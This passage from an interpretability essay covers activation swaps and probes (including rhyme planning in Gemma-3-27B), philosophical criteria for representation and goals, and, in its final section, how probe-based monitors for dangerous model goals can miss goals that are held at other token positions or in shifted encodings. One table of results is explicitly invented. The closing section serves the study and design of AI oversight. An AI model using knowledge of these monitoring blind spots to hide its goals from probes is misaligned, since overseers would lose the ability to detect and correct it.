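| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

The two prompts in a pair differ only in that last word, so the middle column, as in the maze, amounts to editing the prompt. It shows roughly how often each model produces the rhyme at all. Gemma-3-27B's 67 per cent at the line break is a strong effect compared with this ceiling of 85 per cent. In the other models, the rhyme can be read from the line break, but changing it there has almost no effect.

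In Gemma-3-27B, swaps at single layers show that the record of the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Swapping at the last word works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as swapping at the line break starts to work. The effect at the line break peaks at 63 per cent in layer 33. This estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, but steering with average differences between rhymes gave the same pattern on many more prompts.

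Ma and Rui traced the move to a few attention heads. Replacing the output of the three heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word had almost no effect, but replacing five heads produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time. Changing only what these heads had picked up from the last word produced it 57 per cent of the time, close to the 63 per cent for the whole vector. Replacing random sets of heads had no effect. Testing one head at a time would therefore have missed this route, much as single-position swaps can miss copies.

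Ma and Rui call the line break a planning site in Gemma-3-27B. Their activation swaps show that later tokens get the rhyme from there, but not that the model has already chosen a word. The line break might hold only the sound "-ight", and the model might not choose between "night" and "light" until the end of the line. The probes don't settle this, because a probe that detects the sound can guess the most common words that rhyme with it. One could test this by swapping the line break's activations between two prompts with the same rhyme sound, where one usually leads to "night" and the other to "light". If the final word changed, the model would have planned more than the sound.

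## What the results allow one to say about a model

The rhyme swaps in Gemma-3-27B did not show whether the model had already selected its word. Subspace results often support only a weaker claim in this way, so it helps to rank the possible claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the variable at a position | Accuracy above all the controls, on fresh prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
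| Several positions code it alike | A probe trained at one position works at the others | Whether the model uses any of them |
| The model uses it | Swapping a small subspace gives the output that a causal model predicts, control subspaces do not, and checks for dormant directions find none | Whether other positions matter more |
| These positions together are enough | Swapping the subspace at all of them, and nowhere else, nearly always gives the predicted output | Whether spare copies exist elsewhere |
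| Nothing else carries it | After removal at these positions, the model can only guess, though its other abilities survive | Whether the model has a backup that this task does not reveal |
| The model has a belief or a goal | Evidence of the role that the variable plays in the model's actions | What counts as a belief or a goal |

These claims are only roughly in order of logical strength. Using a variable doesn't require a shared code, because a model can code the variable differently at each position, as three of the robot models may do with their instructions. But if a set of positions is enough, the model must use what they hold.

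A successful joint swap shows that the chosen positions determine the output when the others carry a different value, but the others may also carry the variable. In the toy version of Mara's story, a later layer takes the sign of the sum of three positions. Swapping two of them changes the output, so two are enough. But if we set those two to zero, the remaining position still gives the right sign. To find out what the other positions can do alone, we have to remove the variable from the chosen ones.

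### An invented set of results

Suppose we test Mara's story in a middle layer of a model, at four tokens that follow the name of her goal: the comma, "so", "she" and "turned". There are three possible goals, the subspace has two dimensions, and the map changes along with the goal in every pair of prompts. The numbers are made up.

| Test | Result, per cent |
|---|---|
| Probe for the goal at each of the four tokens | 95 to 98 |
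| The same probes on the embedding layer | 33 |
| Probe trained at one token and tested at another | 91 |
| Swap at "turned" alone gives the answer for the source's goal | 6 |
| Swap at all four tokens gives that answer | 88 |
| Swap of random or high-variance subspaces at all four tokens | 0 to 3 |
| Correct answers after removing the subspace at all four tokens | 71 |

The probe results show that the goal can be decoded at each token and that the tokens encode it in the same way. The joint swap shows that the model uses this information and that the four tokens are enough for most prompts, although the swap at "turned" alone would suggest that the model ignores it. If the answers to the other 12 per cent of prompts stay the same as in the base run, the model is getting the goal from somewhere else. If they match the source's finished answer, the subspace contains part of that answer.

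The last row shows that something else also carries the goal. The model still gets 71 per cent, whereas guessing among three directions would give 33. It probably retrieves the goal from the word "harbour", which later layers can still attend to.

If the last row had been 33 and the joint swap had always worked, we would have a strong case that these four tokens are the model's only source for the goal at this layer. We would still have no evidence that the model wants to reach the harbour, because the goal is Mara's and the model is completing a sentence about her.

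### Criteria for representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. Some philosophical theories tie representation to carrying information, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that probes have a direct role under these theories. Harding (2023) sets a stricter standard in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, where a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

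Probes test the first criterion, and swaps test the second. The possibility of error matters because of a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when the goal is the station, but sometimes occurs by mistake when the goal is the harbour. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "station or harbour", and there was no mistake. A common response is to let the meaning depend partly on the later parts of the system that use the state. In a language model those are the later layers, and a swap tests how they respond.

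One of Harding's examples is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding proposes testing such explanations with interventions that modify or correct what the activations represent. We could do the same with Mara. Suppose her goal in the text is the station, but the model answers with the harbour's direction and the probe reads "harbour". We then write "station" into the subspace. If the answer becomes correct, the model had represented the wrong goal. If it doesn't, the error probably arose later, for instance in the map lookup. This test requires prompts that the model gets wrong, which researchers usually discard before they start.

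Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the error criterion. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them, so accuracy doesn't by itself explain success, and inaccuracy doesn't by itself explain failure. Yetman requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and that the state itself play a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour should also cover the range of tasks to which the information is relevant, whereas Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time.

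This difference affects how we describe the results on characters. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model used Alice's trait at Bob's tokens to compare the two, but not to answer whether anyone was tall. By Harding's criteria, Bob's tokens can represent Alice's trait for one task and not for the other. Yetman's approach suggests trying several kinds of question before saying without qualification that Bob's tokens represent Alice's trait. A report based on only one kind of question should name the task.

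Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require a model's representation of what is true to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A model can meet each requirement to some degree. Coherence includes giving opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. In earlier work, they had trained probes for truth on data without negated sentences. When they tested the probes on negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some further training on other negated sentences. The original probes had evidently learned something that only coincided with truth in their training data. A probe for Mara's goal should likewise give correct results on sentences such as "She no longer wants to reach the harbour".

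### From a represented goal to a pursued one

A model may represent a goal because a character in a story has it, because the user has it, or because the prompt assigns it as a task. We expect the model to act on the goal only in the last case. Even then, the location of the goal square in a maze is primarily a fact about the grid. An agent would also need that fact to avoid the square, as would a commentator predicting another player's moves.

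*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains why this matters for safety. Believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as one's goal, although both involve the same content. Beliefs and goals are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards something that could be true or false. A list of the concepts active in a model doesn't show which attitude the model has, or even distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

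Philosophers also distinguish beliefs from goals by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while an agent tries to make the world match its goal. Yetman limits the account of representation to the first kind. A probe for the goal's location also falls under the first kind, since we score it by whether its output matches the grid.

To test for pursuit, we need a second variable, the target, which specifies what the agent is heading for. For example, a maze might contain both a goal square and a key. The base prompt sets the square as the target, and the source prompt sets the key. We then swap the target subspace, the key-location subspace, or both.

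| Swapped into the base run | Predicted path |
|---|---|
| Nothing | To the square |
| The key's location | To the square, as before |
| The target | To the key |
| The target and the key's location | To where the key was in the source grid |

The agent should also find a way round any wall we add. If all this works, the target determines which location guides the agent's moves. Swapping locations alone can't show this. We should also ask the model to predict the moves of another player with a different target. If swapping that player's target also changes the model's own moves, the subspace doesn't separate the model's task from someone else's.

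A goal that the prompt assigns may disappear with the prompt, so evidence for a more lasting goal would have to come from behaviour that the prompt doesn't call for. Arghal and colleagues found a small example in mazes with a useless key. Three quarters of the agent's non-optimal moves went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. The researchers conjecture that associations from training, such as keys meaning progress in games, compete with the instruction. We could check whether the target subspace contains "key" during those moves. If it does, the key has probably become a rival target. If not, the attraction may work in some other way, such as a habit of moving towards keys.

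### The dispute over attributing goals

Even if the target swap worked, researchers would disagree about whether the agent has a goal. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* provides a standard for saying that a network implements a variable. Interventions on the parts of the network matched to the causal model must have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the causal model. If the base and source prompts are always the same, interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy, so the evidence about the network's internals comes from pairs that differ.

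Geiger and colleagues treat steering, which often means adding a fixed vector to the activations, as weaker evidence than a swap. Steering along a dormant direction can change the model's behavior even though a swap there would change nothing, so steering may show how to control the model without showing how it reasons.

By this standard, a swap can show that a network implements O = M(G), but "goal" is only our name for G. The same formula describes both a model completing Mara's story and a model choosing its own route. A causal model with separate variables for the target and the locations is more specific, and an agent that passed the target test would implement a simple planner. Causal abstraction can't test whether implementing a planner amounts to having a goal.

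Chalmers wants to take that further step, and his proposed long-term aim is a running log of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In many philosophical theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries and on how the system uses it. For desires, one classic principle is that, roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. The target test comes close to applying this principle, since swapping the target changes what the agent tries to bring about. Swapping a location instead changes what the agent takes to be true.

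A probe alone would let us say much less about a model. Chalmers notes that probing suits belief-like states but doesn't obviously extend to goals, because we lack independent information about a model's goals to train the probe on. We could label each run with the goal in its instructions, but the probe might then detect only the instructions.

To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers uses a generalised notion of attitudes, under which even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This makes it easier to establish that a model has a goal, but also makes that claim weaker. A maze agent could have a goal in this sense without keeping it for longer than one prompt.

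*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measurement of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, such a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system, and several models may fit. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The goal also need not be fully represented inside the agent. A mouse could learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. The paper also cites research on mice whose brains track progress through a task without having to represent a particular goal.

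Counterfactual pairs can resolve some of the ambiguity. If we move the goal square and the agent follows it, "reach the goal square" describes the agent's goal better than "reach row 3, column 5". But there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. Failing to find a goal subspace also doesn't show that the agent can't reach the goal, since an agent that tracks only its progress has no such subspace and may still reach the goal every time.

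Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. This result has little bearing on subspace tests, which examine activations within one trained model. Separately trained networks can store the same solution in different ways, but within one network the later layers must be able to use the representations that the earlier layers produce.

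They could still accept a successful swap as evidence about a computation and as useful for predicting the agent in similar settings, but they would object to calling it the discovery of the agent's real goal. The observer's choices matter, since the researcher chooses the causal model, and unrestricted nonlinear maps can make almost any causal model fit. But once the causal model and the kind of map are fixed, whether the swap works on new prompts doesn't depend on the observer.

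Studying behaviour alone also has limits. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a model's tendency to use its abilities, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for a lack of motivation. But many reward functions can make the same behaviour rational, as Arghal and colleagues point out in their introduction to Project Telos. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well behavioural data alone can predict what an agent will do in new environments, assuming that the agent relies on a model of the world.

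Conversation is an especially poor source of evidence. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), purely conversational models have no clear distinction between acting and talking. When such a model contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement expresses its belief. When a model navigates a maze, we can at least compare what it says with where it goes.

A wrong move may be sensible given an inaccurate internal map, and we can't tell from the move alone, so Arghal and colleagues combine behaviour with internal evidence. They count decoded maps and plans that match the agent's moves as support for calling it goal-directed, but describe the causal link as an open challenge because simple swaps did not reliably change its behaviour. So far, their evidence supports only the weakest claim in the list, that a probe can decode the variable.

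### Monitoring a model through one position

A developer who monitors for dangerous goals by running a probe on only the last token of every conversation could miss them. Herrmann and Levinstein note that everything relevant to the next prediction has to reach that token somehow, which is a reason to probe it, but the information may arrive as a finished answer, without the goal that led to it. For example, the last token of Mara's story could contain "north" and no longer contain "harbour".

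The probe only has to decode the goal reliably for a monitor's alarm to be informative. Taking reassurance from the lack of an alarm requires a much stronger claim, that the goal is not present anywhere else in a form the model can use. In the toy model with three copies, suppose the monitor reads the first position. If the other two copies change from harbour to station, the model acts on the station while the monitor still shows the harbour.

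The way a model encodes the monitored signal may also change. If the encoding were the same across subjects, a developer could use one probe in many contexts, but Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that this isn't so for truth. They would count a direction that stays on the same axis but reverses its sign as a different encoding. Lampinen and colleagues observed such reversals within a single conversation, and a monitor with a fixed threshold would give wrong results after one.

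A probe can read content accurately and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model pursues a harmful goal in one conversation in 10,000, while a character or user has such a goal in one in 100. If the probe detects the goal in 99 per cent of both cases, a million conversations will produce about 99 alarms about the model's own goal and 9,900 about someone else's, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be about the model. To do better, the monitor has to detect whose goal it is and whether the model is acting on it.

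Joint swaps can help a developer choose where to monitor. If swapping the subspace at four kinds of token together changes what the model does, the monitor should read all four and flag cases where they disagree. The developer should then remove the subspace at those tokens and see whether the model can still pursue the goal. If it can, it is using another route that the monitor doesn't cover. Further training can change how the goal is encoded and at which positions, so the developer should repeat these tests for each new version.
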